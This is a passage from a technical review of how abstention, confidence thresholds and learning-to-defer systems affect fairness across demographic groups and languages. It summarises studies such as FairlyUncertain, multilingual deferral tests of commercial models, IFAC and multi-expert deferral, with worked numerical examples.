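They then tried making the model's accuracy more equal across groups before it abstains at all. They used group distributionally robust optimisation, a training method that minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst. The resulting models had similar accuracy across groups at full coverage, and abstention then improved the worst group's accuracy on every dataset, at close to the reference's rate. The method requires a group label for each training example, which developers often don't have. Two MultiNLI groups still lost accuracy at very low coverage, but the researchers inspected the 20 most confident examples from those groups and found that 17 were mislabelled, so some of the confident errors counted in a dataset test are labelling mistakes.

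### Fewer errors, but no reliable change in fairness

Jones and colleagues chose datasets on which models were already known to fail. *FairlyUncertain* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2024) provides a broader test for ordinary demographic groups, using five standard tabular datasets, one of which supplied two prediction tasks. It compared several ways of estimating uncertainty and let the model abstain on up to a quarter of cases. The table compares a model that decides every case with one that abstains using the best-calibrated method, which relies on the model's own predicted probability. The last two columns show differences between a privileged group and another group, in percentage points.

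| Task (how the groups differ) | Coverage | Error rate | Gap in positive decisions | Gap in equalised odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, US census survey (race) | 83% | 22.0% → 17.6% | 18.1 → 19.4 | 16.5 → 15.3 |
| Public health coverage, US census survey (race) | 87% | 26.5% → 23.6% | 25.0 → 25.7 | 21.1 → 20.7 |
| Income, Adult dataset (gender) | 90% | 13.9% → 10.6% | 16.8 → 15.3 | 9.2 → 12.2 |
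| Response to bank marketing (age) | 92% | 9.2% → 6.7% | 1.2 → 0.7 | 5.3 → 4.3 |
| Reoffending, COMPAS (gender) | 89% | 31.6% → 29.2% | 19.4 → 20.6 | 18.8 → 19.9 |
| Credit risk, German Credit (age) | 93% | 25.1% → 23.2% | 12.9 → 10.7 | 14.7 → 14.3 |

The error rate fell on every task. The gap in positive decisions grew on three tasks and shrank on three, and the gap in equalised odds grew on two. Most of these changes are small compared with the spread between repeated runs, which for equalised odds was 2 to 9 points. Rosenblatt and Witter found that as the model abstained more, both gaps moved about as unpredictably as when it abstained at random. This happened even though they had chosen each abstention rate to give a low sum of the error rate and the two gaps.

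Abstention is unlikely to produce demographic parity, because removing errors doesn't remove real differences between groups. If 30% of one group and 20% of another have high incomes, a model that never errs still has a 10-point gap in positive decisions. A method that sets different thresholds for each group, without abstaining, cut the gap on the census income task from 18.1 points to 2.9 and raised the error rate from 22.0% to 23.3%. The results on equalised odds are more informative, because that criterion compares error rates between groups. They suggest that abstention usually does much less damage on ordinary tabular data than on CelebA, but that a designer can't count on it to improve fairness.

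### Language models that defer some languages too often

The largest recent tests compare languages instead of demographic groups. In October 2026, Yao, Zhou and colleagues tested three commercial services, from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity, that return a probability for each of a fixed set of options (*One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*). They sent each service 1,000 requests of the kind people make to a voice assistant, in 51 languages, and asked it to pick the user's intent from 59 options. A request counted as deferred if the top option's probability was below 0.9. OpenAI's model chose the correct intent for a question about the time in English, Swahili and Javanese, but with probabilities of 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30, so the rule deferred the Swahili and Javanese requests.

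With OpenAI's model, coverage was 59% for English, 36% for Swahili and 27% for Javanese. In all three services, coverage was lower for each of the other 50 languages than for English. The retained answers were nearly always right, with an error rate of at most 8.2% in any language. The people affected here are those whose requests go to a human although the model had understood them. Yao and colleagues calculate their share as:

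**correct but deferred = accuracy − coverage × (1 − error on retained cases)**

For English this is 78% − 59% × 0.949, or 22% of all requests. For Swahili the figure was 32%.

Lower coverage is reasonable in a language where the model is less accurate, because a well-calibrated model should be less confident there. But the gap remained when the researchers looked only at requests that the model got right in both languages, with the services accepting the English version more often by 8.6 to 11.7 points on average. When each language had its own threshold, fitted to a 5% error rate, average coverage was still 17 to 19 points below English. Translating the requests into English first almost closed the gap at the 0.9 threshold, but English stayed ahead when the thresholds were fitted to the 5% error rate.

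*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about groups in general: if every group must meet the same error limit, a group with a high underlying error rate gets fewer automatic answers. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, measured this effect on exam questions in English and 16 African languages, using seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, which are much weaker than the leading models of 2026. To keep its error rate in the African languages down to its English level, a model could answer only 7.6% of the questions in those languages on average.

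Part of the reason was low accuracy. Even if confidence had ranked every right answer above every wrong one, the models could have answered only 51%. The rest of the shortfall came from poor ranking. A randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 82% of the time in English and 60% of the time in the African languages, compared with 50% by chance. Grimbly also recalibrated the scores for each language, which cut the average calibration error from 0.43 to about 0.05 but did not change coverage, because recalibration changes the scores but not their order. After fixing calibration, a developer may therefore still be unable to use the model's confidence to decide which cases to defer.

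It is unclear how much of the ranking gap is specific to the languages. When Grimbly compared the African-language questions only with English questions hard enough to lower English accuracy to the same level, the gap nearly vanished, because confidence also ranks hard English questions poorly. This fits Jones and colleagues' theorem, in which a group's accuracy without abstention determines whether abstention helps it.

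### Confident errors that never reach a human

Yao and colleagues found a different problem on XNLI, a multilingual dataset that tests how one sentence relates logically to another. The error rate among answers that the model did not defer reached 29% in Urdu, so more deferral might have helped Urdu users. Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *XDecideBench*, found a milder version of this problem on the same kind of task, even in German and French. They fitted a threshold on English data to allow 5% errors, but it led to error rates between 7.8% and 12.4% in these languages.

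The two problems call for opposite changes to a group's threshold, although people often describe both as deferral being "unfair to a group". Lowering the threshold would spare people a wait if a group's correct cases go to humans too often, as with the Javanese voice requests, but for Urdu on XNLI it would let more errors through. An auditor can detect heavy deferral from coverage by group, without knowing the right answers, but can find confident errors only by checking a sample of the retained cases.

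A model can defer many people in a group and still be wrong about many of those it keeps. In the constructed example, the model defers two thirds of group 3 and is wrong on 68% of the rest. No single threshold fixes this, because the model's confidence is misleading for that group. The model has to improve, as it did when Jones and colleagues changed the training method.

### Few tests cover protected groups

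Tests of language models that abstain rarely report results by race, gender or age. In medicine and content moderation, the evidence by group still comes mostly from older models, such as those Jones and colleagues tested on X-rays and online comments. Evaluations of abstention also typically check only broad protected groups and miss disparities between smaller subgroups, according to *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026).

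The closest test in hiring is *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026). It gave nine language models, released in 2024 and 2025, pairs of résumés for the same job. Each model could pick a candidate or decline to choose. When one candidate was clearly better qualified, needless abstentions made up a median of 93% of errors across the models. That resembles heavy deferral. Error rates were similar for candidates of different races and genders.

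When the two candidates were equally qualified, the right response was to abstain. For software engineers, the models' abstention rates ranged from 18% (Llama 3.1 8B) to 99% (Gemini 2.5 Pro). In pairs where the résumés mentioned an award or membership that revealed race and gender, the models wrongly preferred a White man in 14% of cases, compared with an average of 24% for Black men, Black women and White women. A recruiter who reviewed only the pairs on which a model abstained would not see these errors.

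Castleman and colleagues also found that abstention depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. When a person rephrased the instructions, Gemma 3 12B's abstention rate on equal pairs rose from 37% to 89%. A measured difference between groups may therefore hold only for the prompt used.

In *When AI Should Not Decide*, Alsayed (2026) compared four deferral rules for automated job interviews on 216 synthetic answers. One rule deferred an answer if rewording it changed the model's recommendation. This rule added 11 deferrals, and in 10 of them the original recommendation had agreed with the reference judgement, which was largely produced with AI. Such needless deferrals could affect candidates who speak in a particular way more often, but the study did not compare protected groups.

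### What the missing human could change

A wider gap on retained cases does not mean a wider gap for everyone. The constructed example with three groups shows how far apart the two can be:

| | Model alone | Model with abstention, retained cases only | Everyone, if humans never err | Everyone, if humans err on 20% of deferred cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 error | 16% | 4% | 2% | 12% |
| Group 2 error | 40% | 32% | 11% | 24% |
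| Group 3 error | 60% | 68% | 23% | 36% |
| Gap between groups 1 and 3 | 44 points | 64 points | 20 points | 24 points |

On retained cases, abstention raises group 3's error rate and widens the gap by 20 points. Across all cases, it cuts group 3's error rate by more than a third and nearly halves the gap, provided the reviewers are equally good with each group. Group 3 benefits because the model would have got 56% of the group's deferred cases wrong, and a human can easily do better than that. If the reviewers relied on the same misleading cue as the model and erred on 60% of these cases, group 3's overall error rate would be 63%, higher than under the model alone.

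Retained cases can also look fairer than the whole process, as in the earlier example of groups A and B. In the voice-assistant test of OpenAI's model, confident errors were 3.0% of all English requests and 2.2% of all Javanese ones, so Javanese speakers appear slightly better off. But humans would handle 73% of Javanese requests and only 41% of English ones. If they erred on 5% of deferred requests in both languages, the whole-system error rates would be 5.1% for English and 5.8% for Javanese. If the company had few staff who spoke Javanese and they erred on 20% of deferred Javanese requests, the Javanese rate would be 16.8%.

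## Deferral rules designed to be fair

A single confidence threshold ignores group membership, so it narrows some gaps and widens others. Several researchers have instead built a fairness requirement into the rule for deferring cases. Such rules can control how many people from each group the model defers and equalise some measures across groups among the cases it decides itself. But none of the tests of these rules includes a person who decides the deferred cases, and some rules send reviewers very different cases from each group.

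### Equal approval rates at a chosen deferral rate

Schreuder and Chzhen (2021), in *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, let a designer choose the coverage for each group, for example 80% of women and 80% of men, to suit the number of reviewers available. Their method looks for the rule with the fewest errors on retained cases. The rule must meet the chosen coverage and satisfy demographic parity among the people it retains, which means the model gives positive decisions to the same share of retained women as retained men.

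Write *η* for the probability that a person is truly positive, given their features and group. The optimal rule defers the person when:

**|*η* − (½ + *c*)| ≤ *w***

Outside the deferred band, the model predicts positive if *η* is above ½ + *c* and negative if it is below. Each group has its own *c* and *w*. Without the parity requirement, *c* would be zero and the model would defer cases with *η* around ½. Parity moves the centre of the band, and parity and coverage together set its width.

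In effect, the rule ranks each group by score, approves the top, refuses the bottom and defers the people in between. With 80% coverage and a 50% approval rate, the model approves the top 40% of each group and refuses the bottom 40%. The designer can set these cut-offs using only the scores of some people from each group, without knowing their true outcomes. The method takes scores from any existing model, adds a little random noise to break ties, and finds the cut-offs by solving a linear program.

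The coverage and parity guarantees hold even if the scores are poor, though accuracy is then lower. The paper's bound implies with 95% confidence that deferral rates will be within about 3.4 percentage points of their targets, given unlabelled data on 5,000 people from each of two groups. With 500 people from each, the margin is about 11 points. The bound for parity is much looser.

Schreuder and Chzhen tested the method on the Adult census data and on German Credit, with sex as the protected attribute and deferral rates from 1% to 20%. On Adult, moderate deferral was enough to match or exceed the original model's accuracy for both sexes while keeping approval rates equal. On German Credit, deferring 1% of cases was enough to maintain accuracy and bring approval rates much closer together, although results varied more because the dataset has only 1,000 people. They conclude that deferral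 can remove the loss of accuracy that usually comes with equalizing approval rates.

That conclusion depends on the comparison, because the original model had to decide every case. A constructed example with calibrated scores shows the difference:

| Score | People in group 1 | People in group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 500 | 300 |
| 0.6 | 200 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 300 | 500 |

| Rule | Approval rate on retained cases, groups 1 and 2 | Error rate on retained cases, each group |
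|---|---|---|
| One threshold at 0.5, no deferral | 70% and 30% | 16% |
| Parity, no deferral | 50% and 50% | 20% |
| Parity, 20% of each group deferred | 50% and 50% | 16% |
| Ordinary deferral of the least certain 20% | 62.5% and 37.5% | 10% |

Achieving parity does not lower accuracy compared with the model that never defers, but it lowers accuracy by 6 points compared with ordinary deferral, which uses the same number of reviews. Rules can also equalise approval rates without abstaining. In Rosenblatt and Witter's comparison, methods that never abstained scored best on five of six fairness measures.

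### What parity leaves to the reviewers

Schreuder and Chzhen assume a practitioner "able to treat unclassified instances in an accurate and fair manner", and warn users not to overlook this assumption. They have some reason to make it, since a reviewer may be able to get more information, as when a doctor orders another test.

In the example, though, no reviewer can be both accurate and fair in the sense of demographic parity. The model defers 200 people from each group. In group 1, 100 of them have a score of 0.9 and 100 have 0.6, and 150 are truly positive. In group 2, 100 have a score of 0.4 and 100 have 0.1, and 50 are truly positive. Error-free reviewers would therefore approve 150 people in group 1 and 50 in group 2, bringing the overall approval rates to 55% and 45%. To keep both rates at 50%, they would have to wrongly refuse 50 people in group 1 and wrongly approve 50 in group 2.

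The rule still narrows the gap in approval rates, which was 40 points under the original model. The gap is 10 points with error-free reviewers and 20 points if reviewers simply follow the scores. In the latter case, however, the overall error rate rises from 16% to 18%, because the model made some decisions against the scores to reach parity.

### Abstaining without raising any group's error rate

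Yin, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Classifiers that Abstain Without Harm*, calculate approval rates over everyone, including people whose cases are deferred. If a model approves 30% of a group and then defers some of the people it would have refused, its approval rate stays at 30%. The rate would rise if it were calculated only over the cases the model decides itself, even though the model had approved nobody new.

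The method minimises errors on retained cases under three limits. The designer caps the gap between groups in either approval rates or error rates, and also caps each group's deferral rate. Under the third limit, called "no harm", a group's error rate on retained cases may not exceed its error rate under the original model by more than any slack the designer allows. The method can also reverse some of the original predictions to make these limits easier to meet.

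Yin and colleagues first use an integer program, which searches over yes-or-no choices, to determine whether to keep each prediction in the training data, reverse it or abstain. The program requires the true answers, which nobody has for a new applicant, so they train neural networks to reproduce its choices. The networks matched the program on 76% to 98% of training cases, depending on the dataset and settings. In tests on Adult, COMPAS and a law-school dataset, the method generally narrowed gaps more than two earlier abstention methods and lost little accuracy. But accuracy fell slightly for some groups, so the no-harm condition holds only approximately in practice.

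The paper also proves how much deferral demographic parity requires. With no slack in the no-harm condition, the group with the higher base rate needs a permitted deferral rate of at least:

**1 − (1 + *ε* + *e*₁ − *g*) / (1 − *e*₂)**

Here *ε* is the permitted gap in approval rates, *g* is the difference in base rates, *e*₁ is the original error rate of the group with the lower base rate, and *e*₂ is the other group's. If the base rates differ by 30 points and both error rates are 10%, the limit must be at least 5.6% when the permitted gap is 5 points. No deferral is necessary when the permitted gap is 10 points.

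The logic is easiest to see with a perfect model, whose error rates are both zero. Exact parity then requires the model to defer 30% of the group with the higher base rate. All of these people are qualified. Approving them would break parity and refusing them would be an error, so the model passes them to a human. If a reviewer correctly approves them all, the 30-point gap returns.

Yin and colleagues recognise that people may object if many of one group's cases are deferred. They offer a version that also limits how much deferral rates differ between groups, separately for people who are truly positive and truly negative, but this raises the overall error rate. For equalised odds, the integer program always has a solution, even without deferral, because it can use the true answers to reverse wrong predictions. The networks that handle new cases do not have access to the true answers.

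### Making confidence mean the same thing in every group

A less direct approach is to make the model's confidence equally trustworthy for every group and then use an ordinary threshold. *Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency* (Bu, Lee and colleagues, 2021) trains a model to satisfy *sufficiency*, which means that, given the features the model extracts from a case, the person's group provides no further information about the true answer.

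Sufficient features make it possible to calibrate scores within each group. Bu and colleagues prove that with such scores, every group's accuracy and positive predictive value start above 50% and rise with the confidence threshold. For numerical predictions, such as costs, *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (2021) similarly proves that the average squared error falls in every group as the model abstains more.

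The training method fits a separate predictor for each group on top of shared features. If a group's own predictor does better than one chosen at random from all the groups, group membership still carries information, and the method adjusts the features to reduce the difference. On four datasets, this reduced the area between the two groups' curves of positive predictive value against coverage. One of these was Adult, from which the researchers had removed all but 50 of the high earners of one sex to create a strong bias. On this altered dataset, the area between the curves fell from 0.220 to 0.021, but the area under the accuracy curve also fell, from 0.931 to 0.887. On chest X-rays, the area between the curves fell from 0.064 to 0.031 with no loss of accuracy.

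The theorem covers groups such as men and women, but not groups defined partly by the true answer, such as the blond men in Bu and colleagues' CelebA data. If few men are blond, a calibrated model can give most blond men a low probability of being blond. Among the blond men whose cases the model doesn't defer, a higher threshold may then leave mostly errors. Benger and Ligett note that even with calibrated scores, a single threshold generally leaves positive predictive values unequal across groups.

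### Abstaining when the evidence rules out both answers

Low confidence can mean that a model's training data include too few similar people, or that they include many whose outcomes differ. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* proposes abstaining only in the second situation. The method groups people who share every recorded characteristic, including protected ones such as race and sex, into cells and requires the same prediction, positive or negative, for everyone in a cell.

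Suppose *T* of the *N* people in a cell are positive. Starting from a uniform prior, the method computes a Beta(*T* + 1, *N* − *T* + 1) distribution for the cell's true rate, then uses it to calculate a plausible range for the number of positives in a new sample of *N* people. It can label everyone in the cell negative if the range includes zero, or positive if the range includes *N*. In a bank marketing dataset, for example, 5 of the 737 people in one cell had opened a term deposit. The range was 0 to 34, so the method labelled them all negative.

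When a cell has 51 positives among 100 people, the evidence rules out both labels and the method abstains. With only 3 positives among 6 people, both labels remain possible, so the method chooses between them using evidence from broader subgroups. It therefore avoids deferring people from minorities simply because the data contain few of them. In the Adult dataset, 37% of non-white people were in cells of 25 or fewer, compared with 9% of white people.

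The method abstained on 50.4% of people in Adult, 9.6% in COMPAS and 11.3% in the bank data. It can abstain even where one answer is usually right, because the data from a large cell with a high positive rate can still rule out that everyone in it is positive. It also does not equalise anything between groups, so if the evidence supports different predictions for two groups, the difference remains.

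The method was 77.6% accurate on the COMPAS cases it decided, compared with 67% to 69% for three other models. However, it based its predictions on the outcomes of all 5,388 defendants, who were spread over 1,485 cells, fewer than four per cell on average. The paper leaves testing on unseen data to future work, so the 77.6% mostly measures how well the method fits data it has already seen.

One COMPAS cell on which the model abstained contained 126 non-white men aged 25 to 45, all charged with misdemeanour battery and with one to five prior offences. Within two years, 45% had reoffended, although the other models predicted that none would. A reviewer who knows only the recorded characteristics cannot expect an error rate below 45%. Deferral reduces errors here only if the reviewer has other relevant information, so the paper suggests either human review or collecting more data.

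### Giving the reviewer a reason

*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) presents IFAC, a system designed to supply some of that information. IFAC rejects predictions that look unfair as well as those that are uncertain, and shows the reviewer why a prediction looked unfair.

In one example, the model predicts with 74% confidence that a woman aged 60 to 69 who works in sales has a low income. The prediction fails IFAC's first check, which looks for a general pattern, because the model predicted a low income for 90% of women of that age in sales but for only 40% of others of that age in sales. It also fails the second check, which looks at individuals who resemble her in characteristics such as education and marital status. Two thirds of the most similar white men had a high income, while none of the most similar people from other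 groups did.

What happens next depends on the model's confidence:

| | Confident prediction | Uncertain prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the fairness checks | Keep | Reject |
| Fails the fairness checks | Reject | Reverse |

The model is confident enough in this prediction that IFAC rejects it. The reviewer receives the two comparisons and can check, for instance, whether the white men were really similar to her.

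Lenders and colleagues tested IFAC at 80% coverage on criminal cases from Wisconsin and on US census data, where the task was to predict high income. The table gives the census results for a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. A false negative is a high earner the model predicts to be a low earner.

| | No abstention | Ordinary abstention | IFAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78% | 83% | 80% |
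| False negative rate, white men | 33% | 26% | 37% |
| False negative rate, white women | 57% | 54% | 44% |
| False negative rate, Black women | 60% | 67% | 49% |
| Largest gap among six groups | 27 points | 40 points | 20 points |

Ordinary abstention helped white men and widened the largest gap in false negative rates between groups. IFAC narrowed that gap, partly by lowering the rate for women and partly by raising it for white men. With a different model, XGBoost, the rate for Black women was 62% both without abstention and with IFAC, while the rate for white men rose from 29% to 33%. On the cases the model still decided, this looks like levelling down, because the gap between these two groups narrowed only through a higher error rate for white men.

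The higher false negative rate for white men may not be levelling down. IFAC also looks for predictions that unfairly favour them, so it probably sends some men with correct high-income predictions to reviewers. Deferring these men raises the false negative rate among the cases the model still decides, even if reviewers approve all of the deferred men.

The Wisconsin results were weaker. With XGBoost, IFAC left the same gaps in error rates between groups as ordinary abstention. Lenders and colleagues attribute the weaker effect to a strict definition of unfairness. In a further test with the random forest, they counted every prediction that matched a general pattern as unfair, regardless of the comparison with similar individuals. The groups' error rates then became nearly equal.

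### Whether the fairness reaches the final decision

The rules differ in what they control, but in each case the guarantee or measurement stops before the reviewer's decision:

| Rule | What it controls | Cases it covers | When it needs group membership | What happens to deferred cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity with set coverage | Approval rates and deferral rates | Retained cases for approval rates | At every decision | Assumes accurate and fair treatment |
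| No-harm abstention | Gaps between groups, error rates and deferral rates | Everyone for gaps, retained cases for error rates | In training | No reviewer in the model or tests |
| Sufficiency | Whether confidence is equally reliable | Retained cases | In training | No reviewer in the model or tests |
| Bayesian consistency | Whether predictions fit the evidence for each subgroup | Retained cases | At every decision | Suggests human review or more data |
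| IFAC | Predictions that fail fairness checks | Retained cases | At every decision | Expects reviewers to use the explanations |

Control over deferral rates is still useful. Schreuder and Chzhen note that a designer could deliberately defer more people from a disadvantaged group. This helps the group only if reviewers do better than the model on those cases, so choosing the rate well requires an estimate of human error for each group. These methods do not use such an estimate, but learning to defer is meant to provide one.

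Lenders and colleagues plausibly reply that a reviewer who knows why a prediction is suspect may decide better than one who only receives a difficult file. They describe two Black women in their thirties who work in management. The model predicted a low income for both, although most of the similar white men had high incomes. Many of the men compared with the first woman had more education and worked longer hours than she did, so a reviewer might reasonably keep the prediction. The men compared with the second woman matched her on both, so a reviewer might overturn it. The explanation gives the reviewer specific facts to check, which a confidence score alone does not.

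Their paper's only evidence for the reply is these worked examples, which the researchers reasoned through themselves. They left user studies to future work. Yin and colleagues likewise propose collecting human decisions on the rejected cases as a next step. A useful test would give reviewers the same rejected cases, with and without the explanations, and compare their errors by group.

Even then, it would matter what counts as the right answer. The census data record what people earned, and discrimination may have lowered the second woman's pay. If her income was low, a reviewer who overturned the prediction would be wrong according to the dataset, even if the review was meant to avoid repeating that discrimination.

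## Simulations of models that learn when to defer

Learning to defer compares the human with the model on each kind of case, using past cases that record both a human's decision and the true outcome. Most of the evidence on whether this makes decisions fairer comes from simulations, and in many of them the "human" is another computer model.

### Comparing the model with the human

Madras and colleagues train the system to minimise the loss from its final decisions, whoever makes them. For each case, *s* is 1 if the model defers and 0 if it decides, and *c* is an optional charge for the human's time:

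**system loss = sum over all cases of [(1 − *s*) × model's loss + *s* × (human's loss + *c*)]**

In the simplest version, a wrong decision has a loss of 1 and a right one a loss of 0, so the best policy is to defer whenever the human's chance of error plus *c* is lower than the model's. Madras and colleagues mostly use a different loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true answer, which penalises confident mistakes more.

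Ordinary rejection is a special case of this. Suppose the human's loss is the same number *k* on every case, as it would be for a human who never errs (*k* = 0). Deferring then always adds a loss of *k* + *c*, and the formula becomes the one for a model that incurs a fixed penalty for each abstention. Such a model uses a simple confidence threshold, deferring whenever its own chance of error exceeds the penalty. A confidence threshold is therefore the right rule only if humans are equally good at every kind of case.

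Human reviewers usually aren't perfect, and they may do better with some groups of people than with others. In a constructed example, groups A and B have 1,000 people each. In both groups, the model is confident about 800 people and wrong about 40 of them. It is unsure about the other 200 and would be wrong about 80 of them. Human reviewers get 20% of A's uncertain cases wrong, but 50% of B's.

| | Error rate, group A | Error rate, group B | Gap |
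|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 12% | 12% | 0 points |
| Confidence threshold, all uncertain cases deferred | 8% | 14% | 6 points |
| Learning to defer, only A's uncertain cases deferred | 8% | 12% | 4 points |

Learning to defer protects group B from the worse reviewers, but it can't give B the good reviewers that A has. It helps B and narrows the gap compared with the confidence threshold, but it creates a gap that the model alone doesn't have, because only A benefits from human review.

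To control such gaps, Madras and colleagues add a penalty for violating equalised odds. The penalty is the average of two gaps between groups, one in false positive rates and one in false negative rates, multiplied by a weight the designer chooses. If the two groups' false positive rates are 20% and 30% and their false negative rates are 10% and 16%, the penalty is 0.08 times the weight. The system's final decisions determine these rates, so the penalty covers the human's mistakes as well as the model's.

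A penalty on the gap can also lead to levelling down. Suppose the penalty in the example applies to the gap in overall error rates. Learning to defer gives an average error rate of 10% and a gap of 4 points, while the model alone gives 12% and no gap. Once the penalty's weight exceeds 0.5, the penalised loss is lower if the model defers no cases, so group A loses its good reviewers without any benefit to group B.

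### Tests with simulated humans

Madras and colleagues had difficulty getting data on real decisions, so they trained a second neural network to simulate the human decision-maker and gave it information that the model lacked.

| | COMPAS | Heritage Health |
|---|---|---|
| What the system predicts | Whether a defendant reoffends | Whether a patient has a Charlson Index above zero (a measure of other illnesses) |
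| Groups compared | Black and non-black defendants | Patients over and under 70 |
| Cases for training and testing | 7,718 and 3,309 | 46,769 and 20,044 |
| Extra information for the simulated human | Whether the defendant reoffended violently | The patient's main condition |
| Error rate of the simulated human | 24% | 16% |
| Error rate of the model | 29% | 21% |

They made three versions of the human. The accurate version used the extra information and ignored fairness. For the highly biased version, they reversed the sign of the fairness penalty, which rewarded the network for treating the groups differently. For the inconsistent version, they flipped 30% of the human's decisions for one subgroup (defendants below the average age in COMPAS and men in Heritage Health). If the COMPAS human had originally erred on 24% of younger defendants, the flips would raise that to about 40%, well above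 the model's 29%.

With the accurate human, learning to defer achieved better combinations of accuracy and fairness than rejection learning. The improvement was mostly in fairness and was largest for systems that deferred often. With the highly biased human, the system deferred less overall and at different rates for the two groups.

The inconsistent human was less accurate overall than the model, but the best combination of the two was more accurate than either alone. The system deferred more cases from the subgroup where the human was reliable and fewer from the other. This required a second network that took each person's characteristics as input. A simpler version that only set thresholds on the model's score could not adapt to a human who was worse with younger defendants, because people of different ages can have the same score.

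Madras and colleagues also measured accuracy in four subgroups, such as younger black defendants. The deferring systems that were most accurate overall also had the highest accuracy for the subgroup they predicted least well, so the average did not improve at that subgroup's expense. This held even though the systems in that test had no fairness penalty. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the gaps between subgroups closed.

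The simulated humans were also unusually easy to learn from. On COMPAS, the extra information was whether the defendant had reoffended violently, which partly reveals the outcome being predicted. No judge knows this when deciding on bail. The inconsistent human made extra mistakes at random, but their likelihood depended on age or sex, which the model could see. A real reviewer may react to an accent or a photograph that is missing from the model's data, which would make it harder for the system to predict which of the reviewer's decisions to avoid.

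Results with real human judgements are less impressive. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) compared seven methods on about 1,000 COMPAS cases for which people had made their own predictions. A plain confidence threshold was 67.8% accurate. Of the six methods that took the human's performance into account, only one did better, at 68.2%, and the method of Madras and colleagues scored 66.3%. With about 200 test cases in each trial, differences this small mean little. On one chest X-ray task, the best learned method reached 91.3%, compared with 89.9% for the threshold. The comparison did not break down accuracy by demographic group.

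### Choosing among several reviewers

If a company has several reviewers, a system might help group B by finding the ones who judge B's cases well. Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2021), in *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts*, train a classifier together with a "deferrer", which decides how much each human's vote and the classifier's vote count towards the final decision in each case. Training raises the weights of those who got a case right relative to those who got it wrong.

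They propose two fair versions. The balanced version gives each group's average loss equal weight, however small the group. The minimax version minimises the loss of the worst-off group. They prove that, with two groups, the gap in loss between the groups is no larger under the minimax solution than under the ordinary one. Both versions can be used on a new person without knowing their group.

They tested the system on detecting offensive language in about 25,000 Twitter posts, which they divided into posts in African-American English (AAE) and other posts. They simulated 20 experts, of whom 15 were less accurate on AAE posts and 5 were less accurate on the other posts. They ran a second test with 170 crowd workers, who labelled 1,471 posts, with about ten workers labelling each post.

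| | Simulated experts: accuracy on other posts | Simulated experts: accuracy on AAE posts | Crowd workers: accuracy on other posts | Crowd workers: accuracy on AAE posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 86% | 96% | 76% | 80% |
| Ordinary version | 89% | 97% | 87% | 83% |
| Balanced version | 92% | 98% | 87% | 81% |
| Minimax version | 98% | 97% | 87% | 83% |

With simulated experts, the minimax version nearly closed a 10-point gap by raising accuracy on the posts where the classifier did worse. With real people's labels, accuracy rose for both kinds of post, but the 4-point gap reversed, and the fair versions made almost no further difference. The standard errors were 2 to 5 points, so the gap is uncertain.

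The crowd workers' individual biases largely cancel out in the average. On average, workers were 78% accurate on other posts and 76% accurate on AAE posts. But 92 of them were more accurate on other posts, by an average of 8.5 percentage points, and 75 were more accurate on AAE posts, by an average of 7.1 points. Madras and colleagues suggest that a designer need not collect decisions from the particular person who will handle the deferred cases, because people's decisions tend to follow common patterns. In this dataset, however, a system trained on the average worker would have missed most of an individual worker's bias.

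Each worker had labelled only 50 to 100 posts, which made it hard to learn which workers were good at judging which posts. When the system could consult only some of the workers, it needed a committee of about 60 to match the classifier alone. A majority vote of everyone who had labelled a post was about 87% accurate, compared with 85% for the trained system. However, the system also had to fill in the votes of workers who had not seen a post. The benefit seems to have come largely from adding many human opinions rather than from finding the right reviewer for each post.

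### Learning only from the reviewers' own decisions

These methods all compare the reviewers' decisions with true answers. A company starting to automate its hiring may have no such answers, only its employees' judgements. Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines*, study what happens when the same people supply the training labels and decide the deferred cases. They prove that if most of these people are biased against one group and the system starts by choosing among them at random, training does not reduce the expected gap in accuracy.

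Suppose four employees screen applicants. Three are always right about group A but guess about group B, with a 50% chance of being right. The fourth is always right about B and guesses about A. If the system picks one employee at random for each applicant, accuracy is 87.5% for A and 62.5% for B, a gap of 25 percentage points.

Now an applicant from B arrives. The system picks one employee, records that person's answer as the truth, and rewards the employee for being "right". For future applicants from B, it raises that employee's chance of being picked by 6 percentage points and lowers the other three employees' chances by 2 points each.

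| Who judged the applicant from B | Probability | The fair employee's chance of selection afterwards | Accuracy for B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee who is fair to B | 25% | 31% | 65.5% |
| One of the three who guess | 75% | 23% | 61.5% |

The average of the two outcomes is still 62.5%, so the expected gap is still 25 points. More training doesn't help, because the update never uses the true answer and so can't favor good judges over bad ones. Once the system has picked an employee, it is more likely to pick that employee again. It therefore tends to settle on one person for B's applicants, and three times out of four that person guesses.

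If the system had the true outcomes, it could instead penalise a wrong answer by reversing the 6-point and 2-point changes. The expected accuracy for B would then rise from 62.5% to 63.25% after one applicant and keep improving. If the company treats each employee's answer as the truth, it will record no errors for either group, so its records would not show the difference between the two situations.

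A majority vote does not reliably fix this either, because if the three biased employees share the same prejudice, they will outvote the fourth. Keswani and colleagues propose starting with outside information about which cases each person is likely to judge well. For Twitter posts, this could be the dialect a moderator writes in or their score on a small set of posts with trusted labels.

In the hiring example, suppose that before training, the system is one fifth as likely to assign a group's applicants to an employee who guesses about that group as to one who judges it fairly. Accuracy is then 97% for A and 81% for B, and the gap falls from 25 points to 16. In a run on artificial data, starting weights of 0.6 for the accurate expert and 0.4 for the inaccurate one were enough for the system to reach 92% accuracy, compared with 60% without any outside information.

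All the experts in these tests were simulated. In practice, a company would have to find out which employees judge which groups badly, which is hard without some true outcomes. If it has a few, it can use them to test its employees directly.

### Fairness as a constraint on the whole system
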